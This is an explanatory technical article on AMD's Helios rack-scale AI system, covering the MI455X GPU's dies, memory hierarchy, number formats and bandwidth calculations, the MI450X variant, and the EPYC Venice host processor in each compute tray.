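# AMD's Helios Rack-Scale AI System: Design and Specifications

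## What AMD showed in January 2026 and what a rack-scale system is

On 5 January 2026, Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip designer AMD, showed a full Helios rack on stage during her opening keynote at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas. Helios is AMD's first rack-scale system, a double-wide, liquid-cooled cabinet in which 72 graphics processors work on AI models as one computer. AMD launched it in July 2026. In November, Su told financial analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks online and running workloads (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026).

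The rack weighs nearly 7,000 pounds (about 3.2 tonnes), which Su said in the keynote is more than two compact cars (Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026*, 2026). AMD separately displayed one compute tray, the sliding unit that holds four of the graphics processors. A Helios rack has 18 of these trays. Su also held up the two main chips, the Instinct MI455X graphics processor and the EPYC server processor code-named Venice. AMD had not shown either in public before.

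### Why one server is not enough

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor with a very large number of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but this design also suits AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. A GPU cannot run a computer alone, so a host CPU, a general-purpose server processor, runs the operating system, prepares the data and sends the GPU its work.

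A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, must be stored in memory that the GPU can read very fast. Ordinary server memory is too slow, so GPU makers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in its package. The MI455X has 432 GB of HBM4, the fourth major generation of HBM.

How many parameters fit into 432 GB depends on the number format. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, an 8-bit number (FP8) one byte and a 4-bit number (FP4) half a byte. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process more of them per second. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which is too coarse for most uses unless something adjusts the range. The open formats MXFP4 and MXFP8 therefore add one shared 8-bit scale for each block of 32 values, so an MXFP4 value takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits.

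AMD aims Helios at models with a trillion parameters. In MXFP4, the parameters of such a model take 531 GB, more than a single MI455X can hold. In a 16-bit format, they take 2 TB. A server with eight GPUs of the same memory capacity would have 3.5 TB of HBM, enough for the parameters in either format, so storing them does not by itself justify a larger machine.

The memory must hold more than the model's parameters. During inference, when a finished model answers requests, the GPUs also store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these grow with the length of the conversations and the number of users. Training needs far more memory. A common method stores each parameter and its gradient (the direction in which to change it) in 16 bits each, plus three 32-bit numbers used to update the parameter. That is 2 + 2 + 12 = 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB for a trillion parameters,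 which is too much for eight GPUs but fits on 72 with room left for intermediate results.

The number of GPUs also affects speed. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPUs must read every parameter used in the calculation. At the 19.6 TB/s per GPU that AMD (2025) projected in an October 2025 blog post, eight GPUs together need at least 3.4 milliseconds to read 531 GB, and 72 GPUs need at least 0.38 milliseconds. These are lower limits because they leave out communication between GPUs. Real systems also serve many users with one reading of the parameters, and many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, but 72 GPUs still have nine times the memory bandwidth of eight.

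ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) gives the same two reasons for rack-scale systems in general: AI workloads now need more processing power and more memory than a single server can provide. Not every customer has such workloads, and at CES AMD also introduced the MI440X, a GPU for ordinary servers with eight GPUs and one Venice CPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*, AMD designed that server to fit the power and cooling of existing data centers. Helios, by contrast, needs a modern AI data center built to support it.

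### One computer and three networks

Dividing a model among GPUs creates a new problem, because the parts depend on one another. Much of the work in a model is multiplying a table of parameters, W, by a list of numbers, x. Suppose a programmer cuts W into blocks of columns and x into matching pieces. Then

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₙxₙ

and each GPU can compute one term from the block in its own memory. The sum needs a contribution from every GPU, and the next layer of the model cannot start without it. A large model has dozens of layers, so the GPUs have to exchange results dozens of times for each token. If the links between them are slow, the arithmetic units stand idle.

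Mixture-of-experts models allow another way to divide the work. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called "experts", which are on different GPUs. Any GPU may then have to send data to any other, and the pattern changes from token to token.

In Helios the scale-up network carries this traffic. It joins the 72 GPUs inside the rack, through switches in six switch trays, and lets a GPU read and write another GPU's memory directly. AMD, in a technical brief of July 2026, describes the HBM of the whole rack as a single load-store domain, which means that a program can reach memory on another GPU with load and store operations, as it does local memory, instead of composing a message and waiting for the other side to handle it. Su said at CES that this network is what lets the 72 GPUs "function as a single compute unit". (The phrase has nothing to do with the "compute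 units" in AMD's specifications, which are the repeating blocks of arithmetic hardware within each GPU.)

The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster and carries messages between their GPUs. Each GPU has up to three connections of 800 gigabits per second through network interface cards (NICs), the chips that connect a processor to a network. Together, three connections carry 300 GB/s in each direction.

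The front-end network is the data center's ordinary network, which connects the compute trays to users, storage and management systems. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* lists it alongside the scale-up and scale-out networks as part of a complete rack, but AMD did not include its bandwidth in January's headline figures.

Dividing AMD's totals by 72 gives each GPU 19.6 TB/s to its own HBM, 3.6 TB/s to the scale-up network and 0.6 TB/s to the scale-out network, counting both directions for the last. A GPU can address all the HBM in the rack, but it reaches another GPU's memory at less than a fifth of the speed of its own, so programmers still have to think about where to put the data. Each compute tray also keeps its own host CPU, so Helios is "one computer" only in a loose sense. In hardware terms, it is 18 servers with an unusually fast network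 between their GPUs. This is close to ServeTheHome's definition of a rack-scale system, a cluster of servers that functions as a single coherent machine. ServeTheHome adds that the principle is fairly simple and resembles that of older supercomputer clusters. The difficult part was giving GPUs this kind of network and then building switches that extend it across a rack.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI GPUs, sold rack-scale systems well before AMD. Its NVL72 racks also join 72 GPUs, and ServeTheHome's *AMD's EPYC Venice, Instinct MI455X, & Helios Hardware On Display* (2026) describes Helios as AMD's in-house rival to them. In the October blog post, AMD compared Helios with Nvidia's system of the same generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, mainly on memory, promising 50% more capacity.

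### The January figures

Su read out most of the figures below on stage. The number of trays comes from ServeTheHome's report on the CES hardware, and the memory bandwidth comes from Tom's Hardware. The arithmetic rate of a single GPU in the table is the more exact value from StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, which dates from the July launch.

| Specification | Figure given in January 2026 | How it relates to the parts |
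|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 18 trays × 4 GPUs |
| Compute trays | 18 | one host CPU in each |
| HBM4 capacity | 31 TB | 72 × 432 GB = 31.1 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 PB/s | 72 × 19.6 TB/s = 1,411 TB/s |
| Peak rate | 2.9 exaflops (FP4) | 72 × 40.26 petaflops = 2,899 petaflops |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 260 TB/s | about 3.6 TB/s per GPU |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 43 TB/s | 72 × 0.6 TB/s = 43.2 TB/s |
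| GPU compute units | over 18,000 | 72 × 256 = 18,432 |
| CPU cores | over 4,600 | 18 × 256 = 4,608 |
| Weight | nearly 7,000 pounds | whole rack |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. An exaflops is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, and a petaflops is a thousandth of that.

AMD calculated the performance totals by multiplying the figures for one GPU by the number of GPUs in the cabinet, so it did not need to run a program on a complete rack. The memory total is still reliable, because 72 GPUs with 432 GB each have about 31 TB. The 2.9 exaflops is a peak rate, which the chips would reach only if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. Real programs fall short of it, partly because of the exchanges between GPUs described above.

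The number format matters just as much, but Su did not mention one when she gave the figure. Tom's Hardware reported 2.9 exaflops in FP4 for inference and 1.4 exaflops in FP8 for training. Doubling the length of the numbers halves the rate. In its press release of the same day, AMD (2026) rounded the higher figure to "up to 3 AI exaflops", again without a format. The same release describes Alice Recoque, which will use another AMD GPU, as France's first exascale supercomputer. For scientific machines, "exascale" conventionally refers to 64-bit arithmetic, so these figures do not show that a Helios rack is three times as fast as Alice Recoque.

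In a footnote to the 2.9 exaflops figure on its event web page, AMD (2026) stated that its GPU specifications were engineering projections as of 10 November 2025 and subject to change. The wording also covers the memory bandwidth, which AMD later raised to about 1.7 PB/s for the rack. AMD had, however, fixed the numbers of GPUs, trays and CPU cores by design, and the weight was that of a cabinet it had already moved onto a stage.

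AMD had already disclosed most of the details in the table during 2025. On 12 June, its press release for the Advancing AI event previewed "Helios" as its next AI rack, with GPUs from the coming MI400 series, Venice CPUs and a new NIC called Vulcano (AMD, 2025). At the time, AMD expected the GPUs to run mixture-of-experts models up to ten times faster than the previous generation. On 14 October, it put a rack on static display at the summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs. AMD (2025) called this the first public showing, so ServeTheHome was wrong to write in January that the first was at CES. The cabinet followed Open Rack Wide, a double-wide format that Meta had contributed to the project.

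AMD had already published the capacity, the bandwidths and both exaflops figures that it repeated at CES in the blog post that accompanied the October display. In November, after a meeting with financial analysts, AMD (2025) said it expected Helios to be available in the third quarter of 2026. At CES, AMD mainly added physical evidence by displaying finished examples of the GPU and the CPU, and an open compute tray to show how they fit together. It did not demonstrate a workload running on the rack. Su said only that Helios was "exactly on track to launch later this year".

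## The MI455X processor and its memory

The MI455X package contains 12 logic dies (separate pieces of silicon) and 12 stacks of memory. AMD lists 320 billion transistors for it on the specification sheet for the July launch, compared with the 185 billion it lists for the MI355X, the 2025 processor that the MI455X replaces.

### Twelve logic dies in one package

Eight compute dies do the arithmetic. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of AMD's processors, makes them on its most advanced process, the "2 nm" N2. They sit on top of two larger base dies, four on each. Each base die, which AMD calls a fabric and cache die, holds cache, the controllers for six memory stacks and part of Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the GPU. Two I/O dies at opposite ends of the package handle external connections. TSMC makes the base dies and I/O dies on N3P, a 3 nm process. Their circuits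 do not benefit from the densest process, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

AMD divides the GPU this way partly to limit manufacturing losses, because a defect in a small die ruins less silicon than a defect in a large one. Each compute die also has 34 compute units, of which AMD enables 32, so a die with a faulty unit in each half is still usable. However, joining more dies makes assembling the package riskier. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) describes the design as a bet that bad bonds between dies will cost AMD less than bad dies would.

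TSMC attaches the compute dies to the base dies by hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two dies directly, without solder. It connects side-by-side dies with CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges run beneath the edges of neighboring dies. AMD's earlier GPUs rested on one large sheet of silicon, whose size is limited by lithography equipment. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts the new package at 5.5 times the area that the equipment can expose at once, and its logic silicon at 3,470 square millimeters, the most in any package now shipping. AMD also lengthened the memory-facing edge of the base die from 29 mm in the older MI300X to 32 mm, so that three memory stacks fit along it.

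Shan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think AMD needs so much silicon to make up for a less efficient design, because the MI455X's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic is only about 15% above that of Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Area is only one way to compare the chips, though, and by StorageReview's figures Rubin has 336 billion transistors, slightly more than the MI455X.

The two I/O dies are identical, but AMD configures them for different work. The one facing the back of the compute tray carries the scale-up links to the other GPUs, while the one facing the front connects to the host CPU and the NICs. AMD has not disclosed the whole package's power draw, but ServeTheHome estimates it at more than 2 kW, compared with 1.4 kW for the MI355X.

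### From HBM to the matrix units

Engineers also call a model's parameters its weights. To use a weight, the GPU has to move it from HBM to one of 1,024 matrix units, the circuits that multiply tables of numbers. Each of the 256 compute units contains four matrix units. (AMD gave the count of 256 in January, and now calls a compute unit a "work group processor".) Each kind of storage along the way holds far less than the HBM.

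| Storage | Location | Capacity | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 12 stacks beside the base dies | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| L2 cache | base dies | 2 × 96 MB | 2 × 27 TB/s |
| Local store | compute units | 256 × 320 KB = 80 MB | at least 157 TB/s |
| Vector registers | compute units | 256 × 512 KB = 128 MB | no figure published |

Most of these figures come from AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the GPU's architecture. AMD gives no bandwidth for the local store. The value in the table is based on the peak clock of 2.4 GHz and on Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026), which implies at least 256 bytes per clock cycle for each compute unit.

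To load a block of weights from HBM, a program divides it into tiles small enough for the local store, a memory inside the compute unit that the program manages itself. The program then passes a short description of the block's position in memory, its dimensions (up to five) and the tile size to the Tensor Data Mover, a circuit in the same compute unit. The data mover works out the addresses, checks that they lie within the block and copies a tile into the local store while the matrix units work on the previous one.

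In the MI355X, data had to pass through the registers on the way to the local store. XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* points out that this kept the compute unit busy copying when it could have been calculating. Tom's Hardware says the new route avoids intermediate caches, but AMD mentions only the registers. Shan and colleagues consider the data mover almost identical to Nvidia's Tensor Memory Accelerator.

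The data mover's request goes to the L2 cache, which is in the base die underneath and keeps copies of data that the chip has used recently. If another compute unit has just fetched the same tile, the L2 can supply it. Otherwise the memory controllers read it from the HBM stacks.

Several compute units often need the same tile at the same time. When a GPU multiplies two tables, A and B, it can give each compute unit different columns of B, but they all need the same rows of A. The MI455X can read a tile of A from the L2 once and copy it into the local stores of several compute units. AMD writes that these multicast reads increase the "effective" memory bandwidth by up to four times. Chips and Cheese explains that the copying happens after the L2, so neither the L2 nor the HBM delivers data any faster. Multicast helps by reducing the number of duplicate requests the compute units send.

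From the local store, the tile moves into the registers and then into the matrix units. Each matrix unit can perform 8,192 multiplications in FP4 per cycle and add each product to a running sum. Since the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, the peak rate of the GPU is

256 compute units × 4 matrix units × 8,192 × 2 × 2.4 GHz = 40.27 petaflops,

which AMD gives as 40.26. At this rate the matrix units perform about 750 operations for every byte that the two L2 caches can deliver. A program can get near the peak only if it uses each tile many times after loading it, which is why AMD doubled the size of the local store.

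### Two separate L2 caches

AMD gives the size of the L2 cache as 192 MB, but published descriptions differ on whether it is one cache or two. AMD called it a "global L2" at Hot Chips, a processor design conference, in August 2026, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The term suggests a single pool that every compute unit can use. However, Chips and Cheese states that a compute unit cannot access the cache on the other base die, and ServeTheHome states the same in its article on the chip.

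AMD does not address the question directly in the white paper. It describes 96 blocks of 1 MB on each base die, with 27 TB/s per die, and adds the two dies' bandwidths to get 54 TB/s for the GPU, which fits two separate caches. Both independent articles are explicit and nothing in the white paper contradicts them, so a compute unit can almost certainly reach only 96 MB. The word "global" can still be accurate in another sense, because either cache can hold data from any address in the GPU's memory.

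When all 256 compute units use the same weights, each L2 cache keeps its own copy, so the GPU can cache only 96 MB of distinct data. It can use the full 192 MB when the two halves of the GPU work on different weights.

Half the HBM is attached to each base die, so data often has to cross between them. In the simplest mode, the GPU spreads addresses evenly over all 12 stacks, so about half of the data each side uses is on the other side. At full memory bandwidth, 5.8 TB/s crosses in each direction. Chips and Cheese puts the capacity of the link between the base dies at about 14 TB/s in total, or 7 TB/s each way, which is enough but leaves little to spare. If the operator sets up the GPU as two memory regions, a program can avoid most of this traffic by keeping its data in the nearer one.

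Each compute die in the MI355X had a private 4 MB L2 cache, and all the dies shared a 256 MB Infinity Cache. Total L2 has since grown from 32 MB to 192 MB, which AMD describes as a substantial expansion. AMD also removed the Infinity Cache, so the combined capacity of both kinds of cache fell from 288 MB to 192 MB, but the new caches have three times the bandwidth of the old Infinity Cache.

AMD's second reason concerns atomic operations, which let several threads update the same value in memory without overwriting each other's work. With eight private caches, a change made by one compute die was not automatically visible to the others, so the older GPUs had to flush data from the caches between GPU programs. Four compute dies now share each L2, and Infinity Fabric keeps the two L2s consistent, which makes the flush unnecessary, according to Chips and Cheese. ServeTheHome adds that keeping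 each compute unit to its own side reduces the work needed to synchronize the two caches.

### What changed in the compute units

Like the MI455X, the MI355X has 256 compute units, and the hardware reseller Source Code lists it at the same clock speed, 2.4 GHz. The MI455X's higher peak rates therefore come entirely from each compute unit doing more work per cycle.

GPUs run threads in groups called waves. All the threads in a wave perform the same instruction, each on its own data. In AMD's server GPUs up to the MI355X, a wave had 64 threads but the hardware that executed it had 16 lanes, so one instruction took four cycles. In the MI455X, a wave has 32 threads and the hardware has 32 lanes, so the hardware can start a new instruction every cycle. Each compute unit still has four such sets of lanes, so doubling their width doubled the peak rate for vector operations, which cover the parts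 of a model other than the large matrix multiplications.

Smaller waves also waste less processing capacity. When threads in a wave take different paths at a branch, the hardware runs both paths in turn, leaving some lanes idle each time. This is less likely to happen in a wave of 32 threads than in a wave of 64, and fewer lanes sit idle when it does.

A compute unit can hold up to 64 waves, twice as many as before, and switches to another wave when one has to wait for memory. A thread can also use up to 1,024 registers, four times the old limit. It is hard to benefit from both changes at once. With 4 bytes per register, a wave of 32 threads that each use the maximum takes up 32 × 1,024 × 4 bytes = 128 KB, which is all the register space of one set of lanes. No other wave then fits there, so the lanes sit idle when that wave has to wait for memory.

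AMD made the matrix units twice as fast in MXFP6 and in 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point formats, and four times as fast in MXFP4 and MXFP8. The circuits for functions such as exponentials are only twice as fast. These functions are part of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. So in 4-bit and 8-bit models, these functions can take up a larger share of the time than before, unless the program runs them alongside the matrix multiplications.

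The new design runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do, and XPU.pub expects this to make it easier for customers to move their models to AMD. The design creates more work at first for AMD's own programmers. Shan and colleagues note that the MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so the low-level routines need separate versions and tests for the two GPUs. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, uses an instruction set very similar to its predecessor's.

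### Peak rates by number format

The following table gives the peak rates for one GPU. The MI455X figures come from AMD. The MI355X figures come from StorageReview, except the 64-bit rate, which comes from Source Code.

| Number format | MI455X | MI355X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 40.26 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | 4× |
| MXFP6 | 20.13 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | 2× |
| MXFP8 | 20.13 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 4× |
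| 16-bit, matrix | 5.03 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 2× |
| 32-bit | 0.315 petaflops | 0.157 petaflops | 2× |
| 64-bit | 0.005 petaflops | 0.079 petaflops | about 1/16 |

Tom's Hardware lists the MI355X at 10 petaflops in MXFP8, which would make the improvement only twofold. But the same article repeats AMD's claim of a fourfold gain in that format, which fits only StorageReview's figure of 5 petaflops.

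Moving from 16 to 8 bits usually doubles a GPU's peak rate, but moving to MXFP8 quadruples the MI455X's because AMD added hardware for MXFP4 and MXFP8. A customer who trains a model in 16-bit numbers gets an eighth of the headline rate. AMD also lists 10.1 petaflops for 16-bit matrices with "structured sparsity", in which two of every four values are zero and the hardware skips them. The rates in the table do not assume sparsity.

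The 64-bit rate, however, fell to about a sixteenth of its previous level. AI models do not need such precision, but many simulations in physics and engineering do, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AMD has a separate GPU for such simulations, the MI430X. It has the same memory as the MI455X and a peak of 288 teraflops (0.288 petaflops) in 64-bit arithmetic, but only 9.2 petaflops in FP4.

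AMD also refined the number formats to get useful results from 4-bit values. In standard MXFP4, each block of 32 values shares a scale that must be a power of two. If the largest value in a block is slightly too big for one scale, the block has to use the next, which is twice as large and doubles the gaps between the numbers. The MI455X also accepts blocks of 16 values and scales between the powers of two. AMD says the finer scales make training in FP4 practical. With 8-bit scales, blocks of 16 take 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per value, about 6% more memory than blocks of 32.

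Shan and colleagues found in AMD's published software that the matrix units can also directly process NVFP4, an Nvidia format that they describe as fast becoming the standard for 4-bit models. AMD engineers also describe new instructions that look up compressed 4-bit values in a table and convert them to 4-bit, 6-bit or 8-bit formats just before the multiplication. The weights can therefore stay at 4 bits in HBM even when the program calculates at higher precision.

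### How the memory became faster after January

By the July launch, AMD had raised the memory bandwidth from the projected 19.6 TB/s to 23.3 TB/s. The capacity and number of stacks stayed the same, so the increase can only come from faster signals.

Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, or pins, twice as many as a stack of the previous generation. Twelve stacks have 24,576. To find the speed of one pin, multiply the bandwidth by eight to convert bytes to bits, and divide by the number of pins:

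19.6 TB/s × 8 ÷ 24,576 = 6.4 Gb/s per pin

23.3 TB/s × 8 ÷ 24,576 = 7.6 Gb/s per pin

This is a 19% increase, but the new speed is still modest. ServeTheHome points out that the MI355X ran its older memory at about 8 Gb/s per pin. The MI455X has 2.9 times the bandwidth only because it has three times as many pins.

Nvidia's Rubin instead uses eight faster stacks, which run at about 10.7 Gb/s per pin and provide 22 TB/s. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia raised its pin-speed target to catch up with the MI455X, and memory manufacturers had to rework their HBM4 to meet it. AMD's design can use slower memory chips, but it needs a larger package and many more connections. The extra stacks also give the MI455X more capacity. Current HBM4 stacks hold 36 GB each, so the MI455X's 12 stacks hold 432 GB and Rubin's eight hold 288 GB.

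AMD's earlier roadmaps also included up to 1 TB of LPDDR, a slower and cheaper type of memory, on the same module as each MI455X. Shan and colleagues report that the LPDDR is no longer in the design, and suspect that a shortage of memory chips is the reason.

### When memory limits the speed

At 23.3 TB/s, the GPU takes 18.5 milliseconds to read all 432 GB of its memory once. A program that had to read all of it for every token could generate at most 54 tokens per second for one user, however fast the matrix units were.

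Dividing the peak rate by the bandwidth shows how much arithmetic a program must do to keep the matrix units busy:

40.26 petaflops ÷ 23.3 TB/s ≈ 1,730 operations per byte

If a program performs too few operations on each byte it reads from HBM, the matrix units spend part of their time waiting for data, and the program is memory-bound. Once it performs enough operations per byte to keep those units busy, it is compute-bound, and faster memory would not help it.

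Inference has two phases, which fall on different sides of this line. The model processes the whole prompt at once during prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time during decode. For each token, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. An MXFP4 weight occupies 4.25 bits, or 0.53 bytes, so each byte read from HBM supports 2 ÷ 0.53 = 3.8 operations per token.

During prefill with a 2,000-token prompt, the GPU can use each weight 2,000 times after reading it. That is about 7,500 operations per byte, so prefill is compute-bound. Decoding for a single user takes only 3.8 operations per byte, about 0.2% of what the matrix units could do in the time it takes to read a byte. AMD's engineers also cite decode as an example of memory-bound work.

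Operators improve on this by serving many users together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. To reach 1,730 operations per byte, a GPU would have to process about 460 users at once. If each token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through eight of 256 experts, each expert receives on average one token in 32, so about 14,700 users are needed for each expert to receive 460 tokens. This is one reason to spread such a model over a whole rack, where each expert can receive tokens from the users of all 72 GPUs.

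Attention is more difficult because during decode the GPU must also read the stored intermediate results of every conversation. These differ for each user, so serving more users adds reading as well as arithmetic. Long conversations can therefore keep decode memory-bound even with many users. ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that AMD measured a bandwidth of 20 TB/s in a test of this step.

The MI455X has more memory bandwidth per unit of computing power than the MI355X for 16-bit numbers, but less for MXFP4 and MXFP8. ServeTheHome writes that the ratio rose, which would be unusual for a new generation. To reach its peak 16-bit rate, the MI455X must perform 216 operations for each byte it reads from memory, down from about 310 on the MI355X. The requirement rose from about 1,260 to 1,730 for MXFP4 and from 625 to about 860 for MXFP8, because AMD increased the peak rate in these formats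 fourfold and the bandwidth only 2.9 times. Without the bandwidth increase after January, the MXFP4 requirement would have been about 2,050. A program therefore needs more simultaneous users than on the MI355X to reach the full 4-bit rate, although it still decodes faster because the memory is faster.

### Fitting a trillion parameters

The parameters of a trillion-parameter model take 531 GB in MXFP4 and fit on two MI455X GPUs. The two GPUs have 864 GB of memory in total, which leaves 333 GB for conversations and other data. With the more accurate blocks of 16 values, the parameters take 563 GB and still fit on two GPUs. They take 1,031 GB in MXFP8, which requires three GPUs, and a 16-bit format requires five.

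These are the smallest numbers of GPUs that can store the model, and an operator may want more for speed. Two GPUs need 11.4 milliseconds to read 531 GB. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, each user gets at most 88 tokens per second. Spreading the parameters over all 72 GPUs reduces the reading time to 0.32 milliseconds. It would have been 0.38 milliseconds at the bandwidth AMD had projected. Communication between the GPUs then takes up a much larger share of the total time.

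### The MI450X and other versions

AMD sells related GPUs for other machines, including the MI430X for scientific computing and the MI440X for ordinary servers with eight GPUs. Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's orders are for a custom version with half the compute dies and half the memory stacks, intended for recommendation systems.

AMD added the MI450X as a second GPU for Helios on 12 November 2026. Peddie (2026) reports in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that it has 288 GB of HBM4 in eight stacks. It has the same computing power, network links and stated memory bandwidth (23.3 TB/s) as the MI455X.

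With a third fewer stacks, each pin has to work faster to reach that figure. Eight stacks have 16,384 pins, and

23.3 TB/s × 8 ÷ 16,384 = 11.4 Gb/s per pin.

That pin speed is 50% higher than the MI455X's and also higher than that of Nvidia's Rubin. It is possible in principle, since ServeTheHome gives HBM4's maximum as 13 Gb/s. But AMD would need higher-grade memory than Nvidia uses, even though it designed the MI455X to work with slower chips. At the MI455X's pin speed, eight stacks would deliver only 15.5 TB/s. Until someone measures an MI450X, its bandwidth is less certain than its capacity.

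The MI450X has 288 GB of memory, 144 GB less than the MI455X. A trillion-parameter model in MXFP4 fits on two MI450X GPUs but leaves only 45 GB for conversations, compared with 333 GB on two MI455X GPUs. Models with roughly 540 to 810 billion parameters fit on one MI455X in this format but need two MI450X GPUs, which must exchange results over the scale-up network. A Helios rack can divide a model among several GPUs, so Peddie's statement that workloads above 288 GB need the MI455X applies only to customers who want to keep a model on a single GPU.

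The MI450X should be just as fast for a model that fits in its memory with enough room left to serve users, if the stated bandwidth is correct. Peddie expects it to cost less, but AMD has not published a price or a delivery date.

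## The compute tray and its EPYC Venice host processor

In each compute tray, one EPYC Venice host processor has to keep four MI455X GPUs supplied with work and data.

### What one tray holds

AMD's reference design, published at the July launch, uses the 96-core EPYC 9G76 as the host processor. The host has 1 TB of DDR5, the current type of ordinary server memory, in sixteen 64 GB modules. The four GPUs have a total of 1.7 TB of HBM, so the host's memory cannot hold a full copy of everything they store.

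The CPU also connects to five slots for solid-state drives in the narrow E1.S server format. Two custom circuit boards each carry four or six NICs for the scale-out network, depending on whether the customer wants two or three per GPU. ServeTheHome also shows a version of the tray with standard card slots, which would suit customers who prefer Broadcom's NICs. Another slot holds a DPU for the front-end network. A management module with its own Ethernet connection configures and monitors the tray.

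### What the host does while a model runs

When a user's request arrives, the host CPU splits the text into tokens, groups the request with others and queues the GPU programs that will process them. It then converts the tokens the GPUs generate back into text. In training, it reads examples from storage and prepares them in batches. It also manages the drives.

These jobs need little arithmetic compared with the model itself, but many of their steps must happen in order, and a GPU sits idle if its next program is late. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) gives an example from older hardware, a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The time to first token was 13% better on average, and 36% better at best, with a host from AMD's previous EPYC generation, Turin, than with an Intel Xeon 6960P. Turin's host models reach 5 GHz and the comparable Xeon reaches 3.9 GHz, but the processors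 differ in other ways, so clock speed may not explain the whole gain.

AI agents add another kind of work. An agent is a program in which a model plans a task and calls tools, for example to search a database or run code it has just written. According to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* (2026), AMD divided this process into eight steps and found that most run on CPUs. A Helios host can run such tools, but AMD wants other machines to do most of this work. In a launch article, AMD (2026) distinguishes the host CPUs that feed GPUs, which need fast cores, from "sandbox" CPUs, which run the agents and their code and need as many cores as possible.

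### Venice and the missing cores

Venice is AMD's sixth EPYC generation, and its cores use the Zen 6 design. TSMC makes the core dies on its 2 nm process, and up to eight of them flank two I/O dies in the package. XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* describes two versions of the core die. One has 32 compact Zen 6c cores, and the other has 12 standard Zen 6 cores, which are larger and faster. Eight dies therefore provide

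8 × 32 = 256 compact cores or 8 × 12 = 96 fast cores.

A rack needs the 256-core model in every tray to reach the total of more than 4,600 cores that Su gave in January. With the 96-core 9G76, the rack's 18 trays have 1,728 cores, just over a third as many.

In the slides for the July launch, AMD (2026) still listed the old figure of 4,600 CPU cores for Helios, although another slide in the same presentation assigned high-frequency Venice models to GPU servers. An AMD blog post uses the more careful wording "up to 256 cores each". A customer can build a rack with 4,608 cores, but that is not AMD's reference design.

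According to StorageReview, AMD chose the 96-core part because fast single threads keep the GPUs supplied. Sources differ on its boost clock, the highest speed a core reaches when power and temperature allow. StorageReview gives 5 GHz, while ITdaily's list of models gives 4.8 GHz for the 9G76 and 5 GHz for the 9686F, a 96-core part with the same base clock, cache and power rating. Because ITdaily lists the two models separately, 4.8 GHz is more likely. That is still 17% above the 4.1 GHz of the 256-core EPYC 9996.

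Customers can choose a different CPU because the tray uses a standard socket. AMD confirmed to StorageReview that any Venice model for this socket works in the tray without special changes. According to AMD, the 256-core part has a list price of $14,904 and a power rating of 600 W, compared with $11,434 and 500 W for the 9686F. Choosing the 256-core part for all 18 trays would add about $62,000 and 1.8 kW to a rack. AMD also plans to release a 96-core version in the second half of 2027 with 1,152 MB of cache, three times as much as the 9G76.

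The memory is another choice. Venice has 16 memory channels, each 8 bytes wide, and its bandwidth depends on the modules:

16 × 8 bytes × 8,000 million transfers per second = 1,024 GB/s with standard modules (RDIMMs)

16 × 8 bytes × 12,800 million transfers per second = 1,638 GB/s with MRDIMMs

The reference tray almost certainly has about 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth, because AMD specifies RDIMMs in its white paper and StorageReview describes MRDIMMs as an upgrade. ServeTheHome, however, writes that the tray has MRDIMMs and 1.6 TB/s. MRDIMMs are faster than RDIMMs because they interleave data from two sets of memory chips. In January, Su said that AMD had doubled the memory bandwidth of the previous generation, which was 614 GB/s. That is true of Venice with MRDIMMs, but the reference tray's bandwidth is only 67% higher. Larger modules can raise the memory capacity to 4 TB per tray.

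### The link between the CPU and each GPU

AMD's earlier GPUs communicated with the host over PCIe, the standard connection for cards in a computer. Chips and Cheese reports that the MI455X instead uses a dedicated Infinity Fabric link with 16 lanes. This link is coherent, which means the CPU can cache data from the GPU's memory and the hardware keeps the copies consistent, as it does for the GPU's two L2 caches. AMD expects coherence to make it easier to share KV caches, the stored intermediate results of conversations.

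AMD's figure of 256 GB/s for each GPU counts both directions. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 128 GB/s each way, which is exactly the raw rate of a 16-lane PCIe Gen 6 connection:

16 lanes × 64 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s.

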